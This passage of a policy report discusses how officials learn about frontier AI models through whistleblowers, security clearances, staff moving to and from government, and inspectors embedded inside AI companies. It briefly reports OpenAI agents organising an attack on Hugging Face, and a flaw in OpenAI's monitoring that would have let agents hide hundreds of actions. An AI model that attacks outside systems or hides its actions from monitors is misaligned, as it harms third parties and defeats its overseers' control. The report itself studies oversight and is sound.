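| Federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Substantial and specific danger, violations of federal law, security weaknesses | Pending |
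| EU Whistleblower Directive | People who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act | Applies to the AI Act since August 2, 2026 |

Sayidali and colleagues write that federal employees have worked under the "substantial and specific danger" standard for decades, and that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe before someone may speak. They are answering an objection a company could raise, that the phrase is vague and would encourage staff to report every technical disagreement to the government. A mistaken report also does fairly little harm if it goes in confidence to an official who can ask questions and drop the matter.

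### The European reporting tool

The EU AI Office opened its own channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of companies that provide general-purpose AI models can report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously and in any official EU language. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox through which officials can ask follow-up questions while the person stays anonymous. This is an advantage over an anonymous letter, which officials often cannot use because they cannot question its author.

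The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to decide within 14 whether it can handle the case. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). Confidentiality was the main safeguard for the first eight months. According to Pingen, the EU Whistleblower Directive, which forbids retaliation, covers reports about the AI Act from August 2, 2026.

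The tool could help the Commission with its current inquiries. Part of the Commission's case against OpenAI may depend on which pretraining run produced the internal model that attacked Hugging Face, and any engineer who worked on that run could identify it in one message.

But most of those engineers work in California. The directive takes effect through the laws of EU member states, so it probably would not stop an American employer from firing someone in San Francisco. SB 53's list of recipients includes the state's Attorney General and federal authorities but no foreign regulator. An American employee who reports to EU regulators may therefore have no protection except anonymity.

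### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. All three had pressed for more caution. In August, Balesni and others had written a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and sent a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside investigator of the Hugging Face breach. Balesni says OpenAI had already authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the breach investigation and had argued internally that METR, the testing group that ran it, would not get enough access.

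On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began investigating a leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

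| | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They had raised safety concerns and worked with outside groups | They broke clear policies on handling sensitive information |
| Confidential information | They never shared any outside the company | The investigation found a "significant breach of trust" that goes beyond their letter |
| Disappearing messages | A basic security practice in Silicon Valley | Staff had no approval to use Signal, but this was not the only reason |
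| Wang's access to an executive's email | The reason the company gave her; she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem |
| Explanation | Spoken, with nothing in writing | The company keeps individual employment matters private |

Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. OpenAI's research leaders said in a statement on October 9 that the company does not fire people for raising concerns; The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) printed the statement in full. Balesni wrote that the three researchers lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, according to thezvi's *OpenAI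 Fires Three Safety Researchers*, but neither side has published the messages or findings that would settle the dispute.

A company has a legitimate interest in knowing what its staff tell outsiders about the design of its models. But OpenAI's refusal to explain the dismissals does harm even if they were justified, because the remaining employees cannot tell which conversations could get them fired. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns.

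No public account suggests that any of the three had gone to a government authority. SB 53 might protect what they told executives, if it concerned a catastrophic danger, but the law does not list METR or Greenblatt as recipients of protected disclosures. If one of the three sued and showed that a protected complaint had contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to produce the evidence it has kept private. Casar and colleagues in Congress tried a quicker way to get answers, asking the company to explain by November 13 what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

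Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar dispute from January 2026, in which OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. They argue that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation. SB 53's burden of proof addresses this difficulty, but only for employees whose complaint the law covers.

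### Public resignations

The employees who attracted the most attention in the autumn of 2026 resigned instead of reporting anything to an authority. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September and publicly warned that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. Within weeks, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed slowing the most advanced research. David Robinson, a leader on OpenAI's safety team, also resigned. He told the Associated Press that the White House Accord was "no substitute for hard law" and that model generations were now weeks apart.

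A resignation shows officials how worried a well-informed person is, but it usually gives them little to check, because people who speak in public have to leave out confidential details. SB 53 also doesn't protect statements to the press. Someone who reports in confidence can name the model, the date and the missing test, and can keep answering questions from inside the company. Someone who resigns loses access that day, and at the speed Robinson describes, their knowledge is soon a model generation out of date.

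Outsiders cannot see whether the authority acted on a confidential report, which is a weakness of this route. Coxon's resignation changed what two chief executives were willing to say in public. No confidential report about frontier AI is known to have had a comparable effect, though a successful one might well stay secret.

### How secrecy reduces the chance of a report

Whether officials hear about a problem depends partly on how many people know of it. Suppose that each of *n* people who know a fact decides independently whether to report it, with a probability of 1 percent. The chance that at least one of them does is:

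1 − 0.99^*n*

If each employee independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting to the authorities, the chance that at least one will report is 99 percent in a group of 500 and 18 percent in a group of 20. For the smaller group to match the larger one, each member would need about a 22 percent chance of reporting.

It is unrealistic to assume that employees decide independently whether to report, because they work under the same contracts and managers and hear about the same dismissals. Suppose there is an even chance that a recent firing has frightened everyone. If it has, each of the 500 employees has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting, and if it hasn't, each has a 1.9 percent chance. The average is still 1 percent, but the chance of at least one report is about 70 percent, compared with 99 percent if the decisions were independent. People may also stay quiet because they assume that someone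 else has already spoken.

Colleagues can also encourage each other to speak out. In 2026, Wang and 1,385 others signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 percent of all employees at frontier developers, and many of them would probably not have signed alone.

Companies are reducing the number of people who know details of their models. OpenAI treats its models' internal designs as one of its most closely guarded secrets, and it moved Astra into more secure research environments after finding signs of dangerous hacking ability. Anthropic tells employees not to discuss model architectures even with the METR staff it is letting into its offices, because it thinks that information is likely to leak.

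Companies have good reasons to limit how many people have access to a model, since a foreign intelligence service could recruit any of them. But limiting access also makes it less likely that a regulator will hear of a problem with the model. It weakens anonymity too, because a company that receives an unsigned complaint about something only 20 people knew has few suspects to consider.

### Why employees stay silent, and why some reports are wrong

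AI researchers who are dismissed lose more than their salaries. Much of their pay is in shares, which may be worth a great deal once companies such as Anthropic list on the stock market. An employee whose work visa depends on the job generally has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. LawAI adds that SB 53, unlike the EU directive, does not protect a whistleblower's family from retaliation, and that in many San Francisco area couples both partners work in AI.

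Federal law shields people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only when they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not cover an employee who reveals one to warn about a danger that breaks no law. California's SB 53 forbids developers from using contracts to block the disclosures it protects, which helps covered employees in California but not contractors or people in other states.

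Officials also have to allow for what an employee doesn't know. An engineer who sees an alarming test result may not know that another team has built a safeguard. Someone who reports that the company hid an incident may not know that it filed a confidential report with the state a week earlier. LawAI sees a benefit in this, because companies that want to avoid needless complaints to the Attorney General have a reason to tell staff when they have reported an incident.

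Some whistleblowers will have a grievance against a manager, and others will want to advance a policy they already favour. Authorities should still check their reports rather than dismiss them because of the motive. They can easily use records to test a claim that a particular team switched off monitoring on a particular day, whatever the whistleblower's motive. A claim that executives are reckless is much harder to use, even if the person making it is sincere.

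### Safer ways to make contact

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at Governor Newsom's request, identifies whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to learn more than companies choose to disclose. This protection mostly helps after an employer has retaliated. Officials can also try to make retaliation less likely by making their contact with employees routine and hard to detect.

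*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate ways for states to check that others are keeping to agreed limits on large-scale AI. Three rely on features built into AI chips or devices attached to them, most of which still need years of development or testing. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start using these much sooner because they need no new technology.

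Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes that would encourage staff to make narrow, confidential reports. An employee could disclose that a company had trained an undeclared model, for instance, without revealing its design, which answers much of the concern about trade secrets. Baker and colleagues also examine how to protect whistleblowers from suppression by a state, a danger that American and European whistleblower laws barely consider. Employees cannot safely report within their own country if the government that receives the report is also the one breaking the agreement.

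It is unclear how well whistleblower programmes work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A state could keep the group small and choose its members carefully, much as a company does with its most secret models. Interviewing everyone on a team would partly make up for this, since people who would never approach an official may still answer a direct question. It would also help protect anyone who wanted to talk, because if an official speaks to all 20 people who worked on a model, the company cannot easily tell which of them mentioned missing logs.

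## Security clearances and people who move between companies and government

Employees who report to the authorities usually do so without their employer's approval, but companies and the government also share knowledge by arrangement, through staff who hold security clearances and people who leave one side to work for the other. Clearances are of limited help to officials because they exist to let outsiders receive the government's secrets and don't oblige a company to reveal its own.

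### How a clearance works

Suppose a federal agency wants a safety researcher at a frontier developer to see intelligence about foreign attempts to misuse AI. The process would go roughly like this:

1. **Someone sponsors her.** She can't apply by herself. A federal agency, or a company that already does classified work, has to state that her job requires access.
2. **The government investigates her.** She fills in a long questionnaire about her past addresses, finances, foreign contacts and drug use. Investigators check records and may interview people who know her. Officials then decide whether she qualifies for confidential, secret or top secret information.
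3. **She signs a nondisclosure agreement.** It binds her for life, even after she changes jobs, and she can go to prison for revealing what she learns.
4. **Officials decide what she needs to know.** The clearance makes her eligible, but whoever holds a document must still decide that she needs it for her work.

A company needs a facility clearance, separate from its employees' personal clearances, before it can take on classified work. The Defense Department, which handles most facility clearances, examines who owns and controls the company, and some senior managers must hold clearances themselves. A developer that has raised money from foreign governments' investment funds can expect extra questions. To keep classified material in its own offices, a company also needs approved rooms and computers.

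A company with a facility clearance must tell the government about changes in ownership, suspected espionage, and anything that casts doubt on a cleared employee. An official could learn from such a report that someone had tried to steal a model, but the company would not have to say what the model can do.

The researcher's contract with her employer also stays in force. If an official at a briefing asks her how capable the next model is, she normally needs the company's permission to answer.

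### What officials can learn in return

Officials learn from these contacts, because it is hard to give useful secret advice without asking questions. If an intelligence agency warns a company that a foreign service is after its model weights, the company's security staff will want to know what to protect. The agency can't tell them without finding out how the company stores the weights and who has access to them.

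Joint tests on classified systems can reveal more. Officials can ask a model questions whose correct answers are secret, and the company's engineers can explain why it failed on any of them and whether the next version is likely to do better.

Officials probably get their longest look at a model when they use it in their own classified work. In February 2026 Sam Altman announced an agreement to deploy OpenAI's tools in the Pentagon's classified systems, according to the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that tracks moves between business and government. A company needs engineers with security clearances to maintain a model on such systems, and they are likely to work beside the officials using it. Over several months the officials could see where the model fails, how the engineers fix it and how each version compares with the last. But they would see only the product the company sells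 them, and the engineers on site may know little about what their colleagues are training at headquarters.

### What NSPM-11 adds

On June 5, 2026, three days after Executive Order 14409, President Trump signed a memorandum that could widen these contacts. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mainly about getting AI into military and intelligence work quickly. It replaced a memorandum that President Biden had signed in October 2024, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes. Four of its provisions affect what officials can learn from companies:

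- **Security partnerships.** The Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA must develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. They may share intelligence about threats, run joint exercises in attacking models, and help with vetting staff and securing data centres.
- **A reserve of experts.** The government's personnel office must begin setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of people outside government who can help when needed.
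- **Changes to models in use.** Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.
- **Ending contracts.** Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant waivers of up to a year.

The provision on changes comes closest to a duty to disclose, since a company would have to tell the Pentagon before retraining a model for it. The provision applies only to systems the government already uses. Trump also told agencies to close the gap between the AI available to the public and to national security staff. That would give officials the same access as ordinary customers, who get new models weeks or months after the companies have them.

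Government help with vetting employees could matter a great deal for security. Most employees who can access a model's weights don't need government secrets, so no government investigator has checked their backgrounds. Vetting would also tell agencies who works on the most sensitive projects, which is useful to know. Staff, particularly those who have criticised the administration, may reasonably worry about what else agencies would do with that information.

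The agencies had 120 days, until October 3, to develop the partnerships and begin work on the reserve. Trump did not require public reports on either task, so it is unclear how much they have done or whether they met the deadline. Meanwhile, the companies have been hiring their own experts. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a report in November that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA. The chief executive of Strider, a company that sells intelligence on state espionage, said that foreign states target Big Tech "in the same way" as they target countries.

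### Who cannot be in the room

Many of the people who know most about frontier models cannot get a US security clearance, because frontier developers recruit from all over the world and in general only US citizens can hold one. Officials can give a non-citizen with rare skills limited access to classified information, but they seldom do, and that access cannot include top secret information. In a classified meeting, a colleague from the policy team may therefore have to answer questions about a model in place of the person who designed its training.

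A top secret clearance can take six months or more. A researcher who applied at the beginning of June 2026 and waited six months would have received one in early December, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Officials can sometimes grant temporary access sooner, but a company that needs to discuss a new model next week has to send someone who already holds a clearance. That person is more likely to be a security manager or a former official than a member of the training team.

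Secrecy also makes findings harder to use. Suppose officials discover in a classified test that a model gives correct advice on a secret step in building a weapon. A cleared employee who saw the test can't describe that step to the uncleared engineers who would have to stop the model from giving the advice. Officials can write an unclassified instruction, such as a list of topics to block, but someone must first decide that the list doesn't reveal the secret. The company can't describe the finding in its system card either. If the company ignores the problem, the employee can complain only to people with the right clearance.

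### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Unlike a reporting law, classified work depends on good relations between the company and the government. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and the two later negotiated over how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. The talks failed, and in February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

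Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, but delayed putting its decision into effect. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

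The court's reasoning may make companies more guarded. The majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the designation depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A lawyer at another developer could conclude that explaining how the company controls its models gives the government more to use against it.

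The dispute also weakened cleared staff as a channel between Anthropic and the government, because a company that loses its classified contracts may lose the justification for its staff's clearances. This came at a bad time, since the NSA's director decides which models need review under Executive Order 14409, and the NSA belongs to the department that had called Anthropic a risk.

Then Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and the government needed to talk to the company again. Ten days later, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, planned to meet Dario Amodei about the model. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Wiles had listened to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, which helped reopen communication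 with Anthropic. Bessent could worry about Mythos because Anthropic had published its abilities, and the White House would not have had the same reason to call if the company had kept the model to itself.

NSPM-11 lets an agency that would otherwise have to end a company's contracts keep some of them under a waiver, for instance to continue testing the company's models or sharing intelligence about threats. This is sensible, because a government needs to understand the models of a company it distrusts at least as much as those of a company it trusts. But even with a waiver, the company may not want to continue.

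### Researchers who join the government

A researcher who leaves a frontier developer for a government testing body brings knowledge that isn't written down, such as which internal measures her former colleagues trust and which tests they cut short before a launch. Like a whistleblower, she can also help an agency decide which records to demand.

A former employee's knowledge of particular models soon goes out of date. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 between April and November 2026, so someone who left in the spring would know little about the autumn's models. Knowledge of how a company plans a training run, or decides that a model is safe enough to release, would stay useful for longer.

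She can't freely share what she remembers, because her confidentiality agreement continues after she leaves and describing the design of an unreleased model could amount to disclosing a trade secret. She can explain how to read a test result or suggest a question that any expert might ask, but it isn't always obvious what she is allowed to say.

Federal ethics rules also restrict her. She generally can't work on matters that affect her own finances, so she would have to sell her shares in the company or stay out of decisions that could change their value. For the first year, she would usually need permission to work on a matter directly involving her former employer, such as a test of its new model. By the end of that year, she would have lost much of her advantage over other testers.

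Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, could have brought this kind of experience to CAISI. The Commerce Department picked him to direct the centre in April 2026, about two weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview, but he lasted only days. Accounts of his departure differ:

| | The Washington Post's sources | The Commerce Department's side |
|---|---|---|
| Had he started? | Yes, on a Monday | He was still going through onboarding |
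| What happened? | The White House pushed him out that Thursday | The department chose Chris Fall instead |
| Why? | Officials were concerned about his work for Anthropic | It had decided to go in another direction |

Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) gives the Post's account, and Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) gives the department's. The two are at least partly compatible, because the department may have changed its mind under pressure from the White House.

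A director's ties to one company are a reasonable concern, since CAISI tests that company's models and its competitors'. But the government can usually manage such ties by making an official sell shares and stay out of certain decisions. Excluding anyone who has worked at a disfavoured company does more harm, because few people have seen a frontier model trained, and others at Anthropic may now decide that applying for a government job isn't worth the risk.

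### Officials who join the companies

Many people have also moved from government to AI companies. In June 2026 OpenAI hired Dean Ball, a main author of the administration's AI Action Plan, to lead a new policy team, according to The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump's AI-policy architect* (2026). In September Paul Christiano, a former senior official at CAISI, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. In November OpenAI announced that Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Army secretary in August after disagreements with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, would advise it on national security. Anthropic has added a policy official from Trump's first term to its board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*.

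The Revolving Door Project first found 98 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry, and later more than 100. OpenAI employed 22 of them, more than any other AI company. The count doesn't show how many of them had worked on AI in government or learned anything sensitive there.

Moves like these mostly help companies learn about the government. A former tester knows how officials test a model, and a former policy adviser knows which rules officials are considering. The government also benefits if the recruit knows whom to call and persuades the company to warn officials early. Outsiders cannot tell how often that happens.

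When Christiano joined OpenAI's foundation, critics said that AI companies were hiring senior officials to influence regulation, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). The Revolving Door Project argues that a future Democratic administration should not rehire officials who left for AI companies, especially to work on AI policy or procurement. It accepts that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed some career officials out of government.

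A government that wants to understand frontier AI should be more willing to hire from AI companies for technical work than for decisions about contracts and rules. Someone who writes procurement rules can favour a past or future employer in ways that are hard to detect. A tester is less able to do this because colleagues can repeat the test.

The reserve of experts in NSPM-11 would raise the same question more sharply. Members who still worked at a frontier developer would know more about its current models than any former employee, but the company would still be paying them. Academics and independent testers would have fewer conflicts of interest but would know less about the models.

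### Spying on American companies

A government that distrusted all these routes could try to collect the information secretly. US intelligence agencies have broad powers to do this abroad and much narrower ones at home. Executive Order 12333, which has set the main rules since 1981, treats a company incorporated in the United States as a "United States person" unless a foreign government directs and controls it. Agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about such a company's domestic activities. Their staff may not join an American organisation without revealing whom they work for, except under procedures the Attorney General has approved.

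The government also normally has to show a special court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent before it can intercept communications inside the country for intelligence purposes. In a criminal investigation, it needs a warrant based on probable cause of a crime. Building a very capable model is not a crime and doesn't make a company an agent of a foreign power, so wanting to know more about the model would not be enough to justify an interception.

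Officials could still learn about an American model indirectly. US agencies may intercept the communications of foreign spies abroad, and those spies may be discussing something they stole from an American developer. Trump told the agencies in NSPM-11 to prioritize collecting intelligence on foreign AI, which makes such a discovery a little more likely. Privacy rules limit how the agencies can keep and share information they collect about Americans this way.

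Wiretapping law restricts private individuals too. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national, with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. According to the criminal complaint, summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an encrypted recorder on September 30, hidden in toilet paper, in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room. Meetings there often covered unpublished research, the company's technical progress and its dealings with government. Security staff found a second, similar device on October 5 in a bag Alfozan had left elsewhere in the building, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*.

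Prosecutors have not alleged that any government was involved. In November they said they knew of no evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work on behalf of a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. But one prosecutor told the court that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

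A judge released him on a $1 million bond, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that prosecutors asked the court on November 25 to revoke his release. They said his extensive communications with Saudi officials were a reason he might leave the country before his trial.

Whatever the motive for the recordings, they should concern officials because OpenAI briefed officials in that room, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). KSAT's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the room had no camera when the device was placed there. People who discuss top secret intelligence generally have to do so in approved rooms and leave their phones outside. Those rules don't cover a company's own secrets,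 even when it explains them to the government. Officials who want companies to speak freely about unreleased models could start by offering them a secure room.

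## Inspectors and evaluators placed inside the companies

Officials who visit a company for a briefing hear what the company has prepared for them. Someone who works there every day can also watch staff decide how to train a model, see how the company uses it internally, and hear engineers disagree about whether it is ready. The US government posts such people, called resident inspectors, permanently at nuclear plants. Frontier AI companies have no resident inspectors, but in 2026 they began to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems and staff.

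An inspector who could read OpenAI's internal messages and incident logs might have learned of the staff warnings and irregular activity that preceded its models' attack on Hugging Face. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught that incident because it arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors a model everywhere it runs, and nobody can check those by testing the model alone.

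### What inspectors need besides a desk

In *Send Them In*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, imagines a few outsiders who read OpenAI's Slack messages, sit in the cafeteria, look through logs and ask to speak to executives. Having a desk in the building is probably the least important part of the arrangement.

| Part | What it adds | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical presence | Chance conversations, and a secure place to examine a model | Inspectors lose little if they can read the company's systems remotely |
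| Rights to documents and systems | Logs, training records and messages that nobody wrote for outsiders | The company selects the evidence |
| Staff interviews | The reasons for a decision, and the names of those who objected | Inspectors may not know which records to ask for |
| Continuity | Knowledge of how the company and its models are changing | Problems arise and disappear between visits |
| A duty to report to government | Officials hear of a danger while they can still act | The company may be the only one to learn of it |

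British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices, because almost everything they need to see is digital. Inspectors of AI companies could do the same, for the same reason. The main exception is close examination of a model's internal workings, which inspectors should do at the company's premises so that nobody has to send a copy of the weights elsewhere.

Inspectors also need discretion over what to ask. A company can prepare for a fixed questionnaire, and may learn to give answers that are accurate but uninformative. It is much harder to prepare for an inspector who can request any log or ask a manager how she became comfortable with a particular decision.

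Inspectors can supervise a company continuously without reading everything. The largest American banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and the supervisors pick a few subjects each year to examine in depth. An AI company might send inspectors daily counts of alerts from its monitoring systems and of agents running without monitoring. If the numbers looked odd, or a safety test gave a surprising result, inspectors could ask for the records or repeat the test themselves.

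This kind of supervision focuses on the company more than on any one model. Leicht argues that many of the worst risks come from decisions such as how to set up a training run, and that a government may need to intervene long before release. Pre-release testing cannot reveal those decisions, and a quarterly summary may arrive after the company has acted on them.

### Nuclear plants and large banks

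The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s. It has long kept at least two at each operating site, or more than 100 people across the country's 54 plants. It limits inspectors to seven years at one plant so that they don't grow too close to the staff.

Federal regulations require the plant's owner to give resident inspectors an office and "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees. Staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector is on the way. Inspectors watch operators in the control room, attend meetings, read the plant's own list of equipment problems and take safety complaints from workers. The NRC publishes their inspection reports. The inspectors cannot close a plant, but the NRC can order the owner to shut it down.

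Bank examiners work in larger teams. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps examiners permanently at the largest of these. By law they can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Unlike the NRC, bank supervisors keep their examination reports confidential, so outsiders usually learn how good the supervision was only after a bank fails.

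There is some evidence from banking that close supervision reduces risk. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more of the supervisors' time, with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts. The more closely supervised banks held safer loans, suffered less in downturns and grew no more slowly. But examiners at an AI company would lack agreed measures of risk comparable to banks' capital ratios.

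### Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. The acid had gone through about six inches of steel, leaving only a metal lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the reactor's high-pressure cooling water. Resident inspectors had worked at the plant the whole time the hole was growing.

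The inspectors had seen some signs of the corrosion. Air filters inside the reactor building kept clogging with boric acid and rust, and in 2000 the owner had photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid. But the NRC had come to see boric acid deposits as a minor problem. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the NRC should have found the corrosion and that its inspections had given it an inaccurate picture of the plant. The owner's staff had also misled the agency about the condition of the lid.

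The NRC had the power to act sooner. Similar parts at other plants had cracked, and in late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down for an inspection, but the agency let the owner keep running the reactor until mid-February 2002. The inspectors on site had access but did not recognise what they saw, and officials at headquarters accepted a delay.

Supervisors found many problems at Silicon Valley Bank but acted too late. The bank failed on March 10, 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, which Vice Chair Michael Barr led and published that April, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. In August 2022, examiners had begun drafting a formal agreement to make the bank fix its problems, but they had not delivered it when the bank collapsed seven months later.

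Barr found that supervisors had underestimated the danger as the bank tripled in size. They had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Few of them worked permanently in the bank's offices, but placing more of them there would not have helped, because they had already identified many of the bank's weaknesses.

Seven months would be far too slow for AI, since OpenAI's agents took less than a week to organise themselves and attack Hugging Face. An inspector at an AI company would need to know whom to call, and that person would need the authority to decide within days. However, both cases are famous failures, and accidents that inspectors prevent don't get official reviews.

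### The first evaluators inside AI companies

The first trial in AI ran from July 21 to August 11, 2026, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the premises, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report published by CNA.

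They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, though the two organisations had not verified the fixes. An official could not have learned of these flaws by testing a model, because they were in the company's monitoring software.

Anthropic and OpenAI promised much broader access on September 12. Dario Amodei pledged in an essay to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting company Accenture as a partner, with its specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build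 and deploy them, talk directly to employees, and check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company linked them to the promise of independent assessment it made in September's White House Accord.

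| Organisation | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with access to agreed models and periods |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first; the scope of a second assessment is unsettled |
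| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomed the choice of organisations but pointed out that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this is a resident inspector's main job. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within its assignment, but OpenAI acknowledged that the assignment was narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed.

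### Promised and actual access

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can use OpenAI's Slack and that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, 2026). An OpenAI employee can look up an old discussion on Slack or ask a colleague in another team what went wrong.

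Apollo may talk to employees on a list that OpenAI chooses, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An engineer worried about her manager is unlikely to tell Apollo under those rules, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked with outside groups.

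| | NRC resident inspector | Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators | Apollo's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Any worker at the plant | Direct conversations with employees | An approved list |
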